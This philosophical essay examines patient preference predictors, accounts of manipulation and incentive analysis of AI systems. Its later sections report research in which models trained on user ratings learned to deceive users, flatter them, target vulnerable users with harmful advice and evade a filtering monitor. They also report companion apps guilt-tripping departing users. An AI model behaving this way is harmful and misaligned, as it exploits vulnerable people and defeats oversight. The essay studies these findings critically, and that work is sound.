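In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues made the most direct comparison with relatives, though their models were not language models. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information that health records usually contain, and a third on richer details of each person's preferences. The models predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing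 stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. This is good evidence that a program can match relatives, though only on one question.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose between two treatments 48 times. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would have scored 50. Its accuracy was 53 per cent with only five earlier choices and 64 per cent with ten, and further choices improved it by less. It was most accurate when the two treatments were very different,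 which is when a family is least likely to need help.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested an assistant built on GPT-4o with fifteen people, all over 40. The participants told the assistant which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided whether they would want CPR in each. They saw the assistant's recommendations and the reasons for them only after deciding, and agreed with the recommendations in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent).

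That figure overstates how well the assistant predicted. In nine of the 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and then switched to the assistant's recommendation, so the assistant had matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or 75 per cent. Sim and colleagues did not expect these changes and suggest that the assistant's reasoning may have helped participants reflect. That is possible, but a persuasive explanation could also have swayed someone who was merely unsure. An unconscious patient can't argue back as a participant can, and her exhausted family might also be easy to persuade.

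Neither of these language-model tests compared the model with relatives answering the same questions. Both used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the P4's proponents cite a more encouraging result from outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. On a general survey, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did two weeks later.

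Earp and colleagues write that about 85 per cent accuracy in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the simulations' 85 per cent is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, a simulation would match 68 per cent of their answers (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the relatives in the 2006 review.

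A language model's prediction may also reflect preferences that the patient never had. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes the advice four models gave about two patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Without information about the patients' values, GPT-5.2's recommendations scored 3.5 for aggressiveness and those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.0. When the researchers stated a patient's values, the models always acknowledged them, but their recommendations changed by different amounts and in different directions. Although the models were giving advice rather than predicting choices, the result supports a worry that Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox raised about the P4, that a fine-tuned model could fall back on views common in its original training data.

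Health records are also biased. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on these records could treat a patient's fear of neglect as a settled wish for every possible treatment.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

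Suppose that a predictor were always right. Several philosophers, including Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, have argued that relying on group statistics would still wrong the patient. Their objection can take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. The point of substituted judgement is to respect the autonomy that the patient had before she lost capacity.
2. Respecting someone's autonomy means treating her choice as her own, made for reasons that she accepts and could reconsider.
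3. A predictor arrives at the choice from something other than her reasons, such as her age, her religion or a statistical pattern.

It follows that a decision resting on the prediction fails to respect her autonomy, even if she would have made the same one.

Defenders of the original predictor can say that it predicts choices without explaining them. S's age may help to predict her choice even if it didn't cause it, and she remains free to be an exception. This answers the charge that the predictor treats her as a product of her background, but not premise 3, since "most women of 26 would refuse" is not a reason S would give for refusing.

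The P4 was designed to meet this premise. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites a 1990 email in which a man called John was sad that his friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to live like that. This is John's own reason, but his family should still read the email themselves, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction.

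Critics reply that even when the machine finds the reason, it doesn't appreciate it. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If Grandpa has said that he wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, his family can respect his wish without understanding why he chose that number. I find this convincing but limited, because Grandpa told his family what he wanted, whereas a predictor is used when the patient hasn't said.

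Premise 2 can support a more radical objection, that autonomy consists in making a choice and not merely in getting what one would have chosen. If a neighbour filled in Maria's ballot exactly as she would have, she would get the vote she wanted, but she wouldn't have voted. The objection is correct, but it counts equally against a husband's prediction, because nobody can exercise an unconscious woman's autonomy for her. Others can at most follow a choice she made earlier, including a choice about who should decide.

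Many patients care about who decides and how. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, imagines Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment. Adam has a severe brain haemorrhage, and his mother is the only relative who thinks he would refuse life support. She is right, though he never told anyone. If the doctors respect his wish to exclude her, the other relatives will keep him on life support. If the doctors use a predictor that correctly predicts his refusal, he will get the decision he wanted by a method he may have hated. Mainz sees no general reason to put one preference above the other. He also cites a survey in which about 15 per cent of patients did not want a predictor used at all.

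Predicting whether Adam would have accepted a predictor doesn't solve the problem, since he may object to that prediction too. The best solution is to ask people while they can still answer, which is why Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be voluntary. They also report that only 21.8 per cent of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. Many people who say they want their family to decide may therefore mean that they want someone to get the decision right.

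Even if the objection succeeded, a prediction could still be useful under the best interests standard, as evidence of what was good for the patient. The P4's defenders have moved partly in this direction. The philosopher Schwan asked them whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. In their 2026 reply they choose her values, because a patient who refused injections only out of a morbid fear of needles should not go without medicine once she is unconscious. This is a sensible aim, but the existing tests can't measure whether the P4 achieves it. They compare predictions with the choices people state, so a prediction based on this patient's values rather than her fear would count as an error.

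### A husband and a program that are equally accurate

Suppose S's husband and a predictor are each right 70 per cent of the time about questions like hers. If her doctors follow only one of them, her chance of getting what she would have chosen is the same whichever they follow. If the two make mistakes independently, they agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and when they agree they are right about 84 per cent of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Consulting both therefore leaves the doctors' overall accuracy at 70 per cent, but they know when to look for more evidence.

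The accuracy figure leaves out part of what matters about the husband in care ethics. If he attends to S in Noddings's sense, he keeps attending to her after he has answered the question about the feeding tube. He may notice that she grimaces when a nurse turns her, and his energy goes into getting someone to help her. He is also accountable for the decision in a way that a program can't be, and he has to live with it. The predictor only produces a probability, which other people may use for their own ends. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, some of whom worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny patients expensive care.

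However, being a relative doesn't guarantee caring. The husband may fear guilt, be unable to imagine living without her, or even stand to inherit. The program has no such interests, though whoever runs it may.

Whether his care benefits S depends largely on what she can still experience. A patient with advanced dementia may push a spoon away or calm down when she hears a familiar voice. Someone who attends to her can respond the same afternoon, while a model trained on her old emails can't take this into account unless somebody enters it. Earp and colleagues agree that such a patient's present attitudes deserve attention. For this patient, a caring relative is better than an equally accurate program because much of what she needs comes after the decision or is unrelated to it.

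If S is permanently unaware, the benefit is harder to find. She can't feel her husband's hand or recognise that he cares, so on Noddings's definition the caring relation is incomplete. She may still have wanted him to decide, in which case his doing so respects her wish. But she may equally have wanted to spare him, since such decisions greatly distress many relatives.

The husband's care could also affect how he treats evidence that he is wrong. Of the 26 surrogates, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. A husband who wants control for its own sake has a reason to ignore a prediction that contradicts him, while one who wants what is best for S has a reason to read the emails it was based on, even though he may find that she would have refused the tube.

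## When a picture of a person is used to manipulate them

A program that only predicts what S would have chosen does nothing to her. The system that tried to close Maria's sale also made predictions, such as that she would sign if she felt lonely enough, but it then tried to make them come true. This alone doesn't make it manipulative, since anyone who gives advice hopes to change what happens next.

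### Between an argument and a threat

The closing system could try to get Maria's signature by persuading her, either with reasons she can examine, such as a surveyor's report on the roof, or with a higher offer. She would remain free to refuse. It could coerce her by leaving her no acceptable alternative, as a buyer who also held her mortgage might do by threatening to call in the loan. She would still understand her options and could explain afterwards exactly why she signed. Keeping her company until she feels she can't refuse is neither persuasion nor coercion, because it leaves her options unchanged and gives her no reason to prefer one of them.

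The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is too broad to define manipulation as every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. A man who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little rational evidence of what he is like on other days, and a graphic warning may put off a smoker who already knew the risks. Few people would call either manipulative, so something more must be wrong with what the closing system does, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

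### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make the important things in it stand out. Manipulating someone means trying to move her away from these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. He says nothing false, but he wants to make her anxious so that she will be easier to bully.

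The closing system does much the same when it mentions how much work an empty house is. The remark may well be true, but it makes Maria think about being alone when she should be thinking about the price. Noggle can also explain why the helping system may appeal to her feelings. He thinks no technique is manipulative in itself, since conditioning can be therapy and a vivid description of starving children can be honest moral persuasion. In his view, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person.

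Noggle judges that direction by the influencer's own idea of what is ideal, just as we judge whether someone is lying by what they believe. One advantage is that people can then tell whether they are acting manipulatively. The view is consistent, but it means that a salesman can stop being a manipulator by convincing himself that every widow ought to be frightened of an empty house. He could then play on Maria's fear all evening without manipulating her. Noggle accepts a similar result for a sincere advertiser, whom he compares to an eccentric who honestly preaches that the earth is flat. He adds that sincere people can still be at fault in other ways.

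Nagging is another difficulty, because a parent can give in and buy a teenager a phone without acquiring any false belief or misplaced emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle broadened his account in 2025 to cover this. He now says that manipulation induces a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is a mistake too.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. This describes Maria's evening well. She may know she is talking to a buyer's assistant, but she doesn't know that it keeps her talking because she is lonely, or that it plans to speak last. If she found out later, she would probably feel that the decision had not been entirely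 her own.

The usual objection is that people can manipulate openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses two examples from other philosophers. In one, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In the other, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse.

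A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that once Wilson knows what Adams is doing, she can weigh it like any other fact. If she could resist but doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons, and if she can't resist, Adams has coerced her. But this reply stretches the idea of coercion a long way, since Adams makes no threat and Wilson can go home. Klenk adds that the account makes manipulation depend on whether the victim sees through it. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the account implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him, even though the salesman would have treated a more trusting customer the same way. Klenk also worries that governments that accept this account will teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining companies.

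Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons they may have for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces "careless" with "indifferent" because readers had pictured someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan carefully. He borrows an example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks arguments will win the election, and who would use something else if it worked better.

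The closing system resembles this politician. It might tell Maria the true cost of a new roof if its records showed that widows respond to mentions of roofs, and it would have mentioned her late husband just as readily. The three accounts agree about the original case but disagree about slightly different versions of it.

| What the closing system does | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
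| Works on her loneliness, knowing it is a poor reason to sell, and hides what it is doing | manipulates | manipulates | manipulates |
| Does the same, but tells her so | manipulates | does not | manipulates |
| Hides what it is doing and would say anything that worked, but sincerely thinks loneliness is a good reason to sell | does not | manipulates | manipulates |
| Openly gives her sound, relevant arguments, but only because they work best on her | does not | does not | manipulates |

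Klenk's account comes closest to describing an absence of care, because it defines manipulators by something they lack. The closing system need not aim to mislead Maria or to hide what it is doing. It manipulates her because it tries to influence her without regard to whether she can see a good reason to sell. Someone who cares about her wants her to decide well, so he will normally want her to understand the reasons for his suggestions. Klenk's account also applies easily to software. A video site's recommendation algorithm may contain no standard for which emotions are appropriate and no plan to hide anything, but it picks whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have a reason to watch.

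Still, caring about someone is different from caring whether she sees reasons. A nurse may sing to a man with advanced dementia so that he will let her change a dressing. She isn't revealing reasons to him, because he could no longer follow them, so Klenk would have to say that she is manipulating him. He accepts the same conclusion about parents of young children and a great many ordinary sellers, and says that manipulation, in his sense, is often permissible. Conversely, an estate agent might explain every relevant reason to Maria because the law requires it, while caring nothing about her. Indifference to whether someone sees reasons is therefore good evidence that care is missing only when that person could have understood them.

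All three accounts concern how someone exerts influence, whereas the definition of manipulative use also considers whose sake it is for. Someone can manipulate a person for that person's own good. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He is acting for her good, and even supporting her own earlier decision, so this is beneficial use by manipulative means. Most people would still prefer him to find an honest way. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's explanation is that such a manipulator makes the other person's happiness his own goal but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The teacher who set out to make a pupil love mathematics made a similar mistake.

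### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Software can also learn to manipulate people when nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses how to detect this. It examines four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might include and how researchers could measure each, but doesn't offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the person. If a company trains a system by rewarding it for each signature, one such path is:

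what the system says → how lonely Maria feels → whether she signs → reward.

The path shows that the system has an incentive, but the system may not act on it, because it may have had too little data or training to discover it. Incentives also depend on how far into the future rewards are counted in training. A single video can't get anyone addicted, but a recommender whose reward depends on months of viewing might learn to addict people gradually.

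Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. They take no position on whether it has a mind. They use the term to separate systematic manipulation from something a system does once by chance, and several researchers have proposed causal definitions of intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her may not measure it accurately, because she may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether an app has changed her may prompt her to say yes.

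Harm is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Comparing Maria with how she was on Sunday night works poorly, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of those changes are good. Her grief may ease by spring whatever the system does. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how a person would have changed without the system.

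These dimensions call for different remedies. Telling Maria what the system is doing reduces covertness but doesn't weaken the incentive. Designers can weaken the incentive by penalising a system for influencing people, or by training it on the deliberately false assumption that its outputs have no effect on some part of the user's state. A closing system trained in this second way would choose its words as if Maria's loneliness were fixed. It could still exploit her loneliness, but its training would not have rewarded it for making her lonelier.

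### Training models on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from its users' approval. Users' ratings are free and plentiful, unlike the comparisons that companies buy from paid raters. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both groups and repeated the process.

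They used four kinds of conversation, and at first every simulated user rewarded some form of bad behaviour. Users of a chatbot therapist liked it to encourage whatever they were tempted to do. Users booking a trip disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed. Some users wanted advice about something risky, such as taking up smoking, and others wanted agreement with their politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to hide it.

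We would expect a model to learn bad behaviour when every user rewards it. The more important experiment used only the therapy conversations, and as few as 2 per cent of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model's notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful plans and behaved well with almost everyone else.

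To see why, suppose that vulnerable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a good one 4, while everyone else rates the harmful reply 2 and the good one 8.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Harmful replies to vulnerable users only | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

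Targeting raises the average rating by only a tenth of a point, but the training rewards any improvement. The small difference also makes targeting hard to detect. A company that looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement, and 98 out of 100 users would truthfully report that the chatbot had treated them well.

Williams and colleagues then changed the cues, using a population in which half the users were vulnerable. Without any notes, the model could still recognise vulnerable users from how they described their problems. When these differences were subtle, it had trouble after one message but not after two. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to tell them apart as the conversation went on and made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the rest. In another version, the notes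 differed only in a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model still learned to target the vulnerable users, so a system can exploit a weakness without representing it as a weakness. It learned faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

The researchers tried two main remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into each round, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the first model learned from them. This often helped, but it had a bad side effect in the booking conversations. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. In one example,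 a chatbot asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in such weather.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on published tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Safety training even improved some models' scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

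The researchers also let one of the trained models reason privately before answering, and told it to keep asking why it had its goals. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when recommending illegal drugs. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. If it did, this model would resemble the salesman who has fooled himself, and Noggle would have to excuse it. Klenk would still not excuse it, because training had selected its replies for the ratings they received, regardless of what reasons they revealed.

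All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. The therapy result matters even if only a small minority of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result did not depend on one small model.

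Some evidence has since come from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful plans. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The ChatGPT case supports the general worry about training on approval, but not the specific finding about targeting, because the model flattered users in general.

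### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers usually earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that six popular apps responded with some kind of emotional pressure to roughly 40% of 1,200 user farewells. The app might say that the user was leaving too soon, that it would be hurt, or that it had something to show them. Some replies ignored the goodbye, and some described the character physically holding the user back.

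The researchers then tried such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, a figure that is large partly because people normally do very little at that point. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. A company that measured only time spent would count an angry user's protests as a success, just as Maria's recommender did with her cliffhangers.

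These replies are a problem for the hidden-influence account, since an app that says it will miss you openly appeals to your guilt. They also require almost no knowledge of the user, because the app only has to recognise a goodbye and rely on most people's dislike of seeming rude. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics, so the technology does not make them inevitable.

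### How much personal information adds

If an app can manipulate users just by detecting when they say goodbye, a detailed picture of the user may add less to its influence than people fear. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on this. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

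In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study, with nearly 77,000 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point, on average, to the change in people's attitudes. Training models to persuade and telling them to use plenty of facts had much larger effects. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

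The larger study gives a better estimate of how much personal information adds on average, because it directly compared tailored and untailored conversations across many models, whereas the smaller study's main result came from comparing GPT-4 with human opponents. The difference between "better than a human" and "not reliably better than a human" can also be small. In political arguments, a long list of facts usually persuades people more than tailoring the argument to the listener.

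However, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2 per cent of participants by 20 points and the rest not at all, the average would rise by only 0.4 of a point. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but it is the pattern one would expect from a system like the one Williams and colleagues trained. Political debates are also a poor guide to Maria's case. The closing system has to know about her because it works by finding the evening when she is too tired to say no, rather than by changing her opinion.

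### Building systems that know less about people

One response is to build systems that don't model people. In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for putting more effort into this. A system that knows nothing about how people think would be much less able to manipulate them.

Their most interesting argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of people. Suppose an advanced AI designs a city's transport network, and the people who examine the design think it is excellent. If the AI has no model of people, their approval is good evidence that the network is well designed, because the AI could not have aimed at approval. If it does have one, the design may be partly good and partly just the kind of thing people approve of, and the examiners can't easily tell which. The booking chatbot shows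 how this can happen. GPT-4o-mini checked the chatbot's conversations for harm, and training then favoured a kind of deception that GPT-4o-mini tended to miss.

Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that their proposal has a drawback, since many of the things people want from AI involve people. A program can design a bridge or search for a proof without knowing anything about its users, but if it knew nothing about a widow deciding whether to sell her house, it could give her only the general advice found in a leaflet.

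Leaving out the model of a person is also harder than it sounds, because a system that learns from human writing learns a great deal about people, even without a profile of its user. When Williams and colleagues removed the notes about their simulated users, the model still identified the vulnerable ones from what they wrote. Deleting stored notes would therefore protect Maria from a system that relies on them, but not from one that can learn the same things in a ten-minute conversation with her.

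A more modest version of the proposal would withhold only the facts that are easiest to abuse, but these are often the facts a helper most needs. If neither system were given the fact that Maria tends to agree with the last speaker, the closing system would lose its most effective tactic, but the helping system might give its opinion straight away, and she would probably agree with it.

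## Finding a motive by what behaviour follows

Controlling what a system knows about Maria doesn't reveal what it is trying to do. Psychologists face the same problem with people, who may help because they want someone else to be better off or because they want something for themselves. The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades designing experiments to distinguish these motives from people's behaviour.

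### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson observed that people who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. By empathy he meant feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender, as distinct from personal distress, such as alarm or anxiety. He thought empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's well-being. The obvious alternative is that people help because watching someone suffer is unpleasant and helping makes it stop. Both explanations predict that people will help when that is the only way to end the unpleasantness, so Batson let some people end it by leaving instead.

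The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, trying to perform a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working with the researchers, and the broadcast was a recording. After her second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the watching student had a chance to take her place. Some students could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials.

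To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. People tend to feel more for those they think are like them, so the researchers made her answers either very similar to the student's own or very different. The percentages of students who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
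|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The students with little empathy behaved as if they wanted relief. Most helped when the alternative was staying for eight more trials, but few did when they could leave. The students with more empathy mostly helped in both conditions. Each group had 11 people, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one student, while the difference between 18 and 91 per cent is eight. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview in a psychology magazine, counts more than half a dozen experiments that used this logic, with consistent results.

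In one variation, Batson's team told students that the shocks would be clearly painful. Even students who felt a lot of empathy then tended to help only when leaving was hard. The team had expected this, because a desire to spare Elaine pain can be weaker than the desire to avoid it oneself. The test therefore shows which motive is stronger when helping requires a given sacrifice, and the weaker motive may still be real.

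### Other reasons to help Elaine

Leaving may not bring relief, because a person can go on thinking about the victim. Someone who walked away from her distressed mother would keep thinking about her, and a student who felt for Elaine might have expected the same. Helping would then be the only way to feel better in either condition, and the relief explanation would fit the results as well as Batson's does. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested this possibility by varying how easily people thought they could forget the victim. People who felt empathy still helped when they expected to forget her easily, which is good evidence against this version of the relief explanation.

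People might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy when things improve, a suspicion that Byrnes's hypothesis about compassion also raised. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) tests this explanation in three experiments. In the first, only some potential helpers expected to hear afterwards how the woman they helped was doing. In the other two, people chose whether to receive news of someone in need after learning that the chance of an improvement was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. If empathy made people want to share in good news, they should have been more eager to hear when good news was more likely. None of the three experiments produced the results this explanation predicts.

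Fear of disapproval is another possible motive for helping. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and then had a chance to spend time with her. For some students, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires so that nobody would know who had refused. Greater empathy led to more help whether or not the decision was secret. But the experiment didn't test whether students believed that God punishes those who ignore someone they feel for, which would have given them a selfish reason to help in both conditions.

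Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people help those with whom they feel "oneness". To measure this, they asked people to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent their relationship with the person in need, and to rate how readily they would use the word "we". In three studies, oneness predicted helping, and empathy seemed to have no causal role. If the helper no longer distinguishes herself from the other person, helping looks like self-interest.

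The encyclopedia replies that two people can be alike without being the same person. When a woman of 30 saves for her old age, she benefits herself, because she and the woman of 70 are one person. A student who picks heavily overlapping circles doesn't believe she is Elaine and will feel Elaine's shocks. This convincingly answers the charge of self-interest, but it leaves open whether empathy or closeness causes the helping. Batson's team pointed out problems with Cialdini's methods and ran two experiments that avoided them, in which empathy clearly played a role. A 2018 study with 680 online participants also strongly supported the link between empathy and helping.

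The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2025, calls Batson's case compelling but inconclusive. Batson hasn't ruled out religious explanations, or several that are neither selfish nor altruistic. A student might take Elaine's place because she wants to live up to a principle or follow a norm she has absorbed from her culture. She might also help out of habit, because helping has benefited her in the past, without any ultimate desire. Batson wrote that there was no clear evidence for or against moral principles as ultimate goals. His method eliminates alternatives one at a time, so it can't rule out an explanation that no experiment has yet distinguished from altruism.

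### What "motive" means for a machine

Batson's method relies on choices, so researchers can apply it to a machine without deciding whether the machine feels anything. Here, a machine's motive is the outcome it keeps adjusting its behaviour to bring about as circumstances change, even when that outcome is separated from others that usually accompany it. Elaine's welfare and the student's relief usually go together, but the chance to leave let the student get relief without helping Elaine.

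In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss a program that shows why possible motives need to be tested in situations where they would lead to different behaviour. The program learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program reached it reliably. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour during training had also tracked the end of the level. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many different places, learned to go to the coin.

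The CoinRun program's designers had rewarded it for getting the coin, so a training reward isn't necessarily a motive. Similarly, a company that rewards an assistant like Maria's for helping people may end up with one that tracks something that happened to accompany help during training.

### Incentives to respond and to control

Before running such tests, researchers can work out which outcomes a system would have reason to track if it pursued a particular reward. The arrows that linked the closing system's words to its reward were a simple version of a causal influence diagram. In the full version, a square marks the system's decision, a diamond its reward, and circles everything else. Adding Maria's tiredness gives

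Maria's tiredness → reply → Maria's mood → signature → commission,

with another arrow from her tiredness to her mood. The reply is the square and the commission is the diamond. The arrow from tiredness to reply means that the system can observe how tired she is before it answers.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of incentive that such a diagram can reveal. A system has a response incentive on Maria's tiredness if, under every optimal policy, changing how tired she is would change the reply in at least some circumstances. A diagram allows this if there is still a path from her tiredness to the decision after removing every arrow into the decision that carries no useful information.

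They illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, gender is unrelated to grades, so the best predictor can ignore it. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects her grades, so the best predictor responds to race even without data on it. Similarly, an assistant with no record that Maria is a widow could still respond to her widowhood through what she writes.

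A system has an instrumental control incentive over Maria's mood if it could gain or lose reward through its reply's effect on her mood alone. Suppose the system gave its best reply, but only her mood became what some other reply would have made it. If the expected commission would then change, her mood is useful to the system as a means. As before, the diagram shows this as a path from the reply through her mood to the reward. If keeping Maria up late gives her a headache that doesn't affect whether she signs, the headache is only a side effect, and the system has no control incentive over it, even if its best policy always causes one.

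The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether it exists, and how strong it is, depends on how much each cause affects the next.

Suppose the diamond is Maria's welfare instead of the commission. The helping system still has an incentive to respond to her tiredness. It may also have an incentive to control her mood, because she will decide better if she is calm. A mother who comforts her baby likewise has a control incentive over the baby's distress. Whether either incentive is a sign of manipulation depends on the outcome at the end of the path.

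Suppose a company wants a recommender to find posts that people like without changing their views. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

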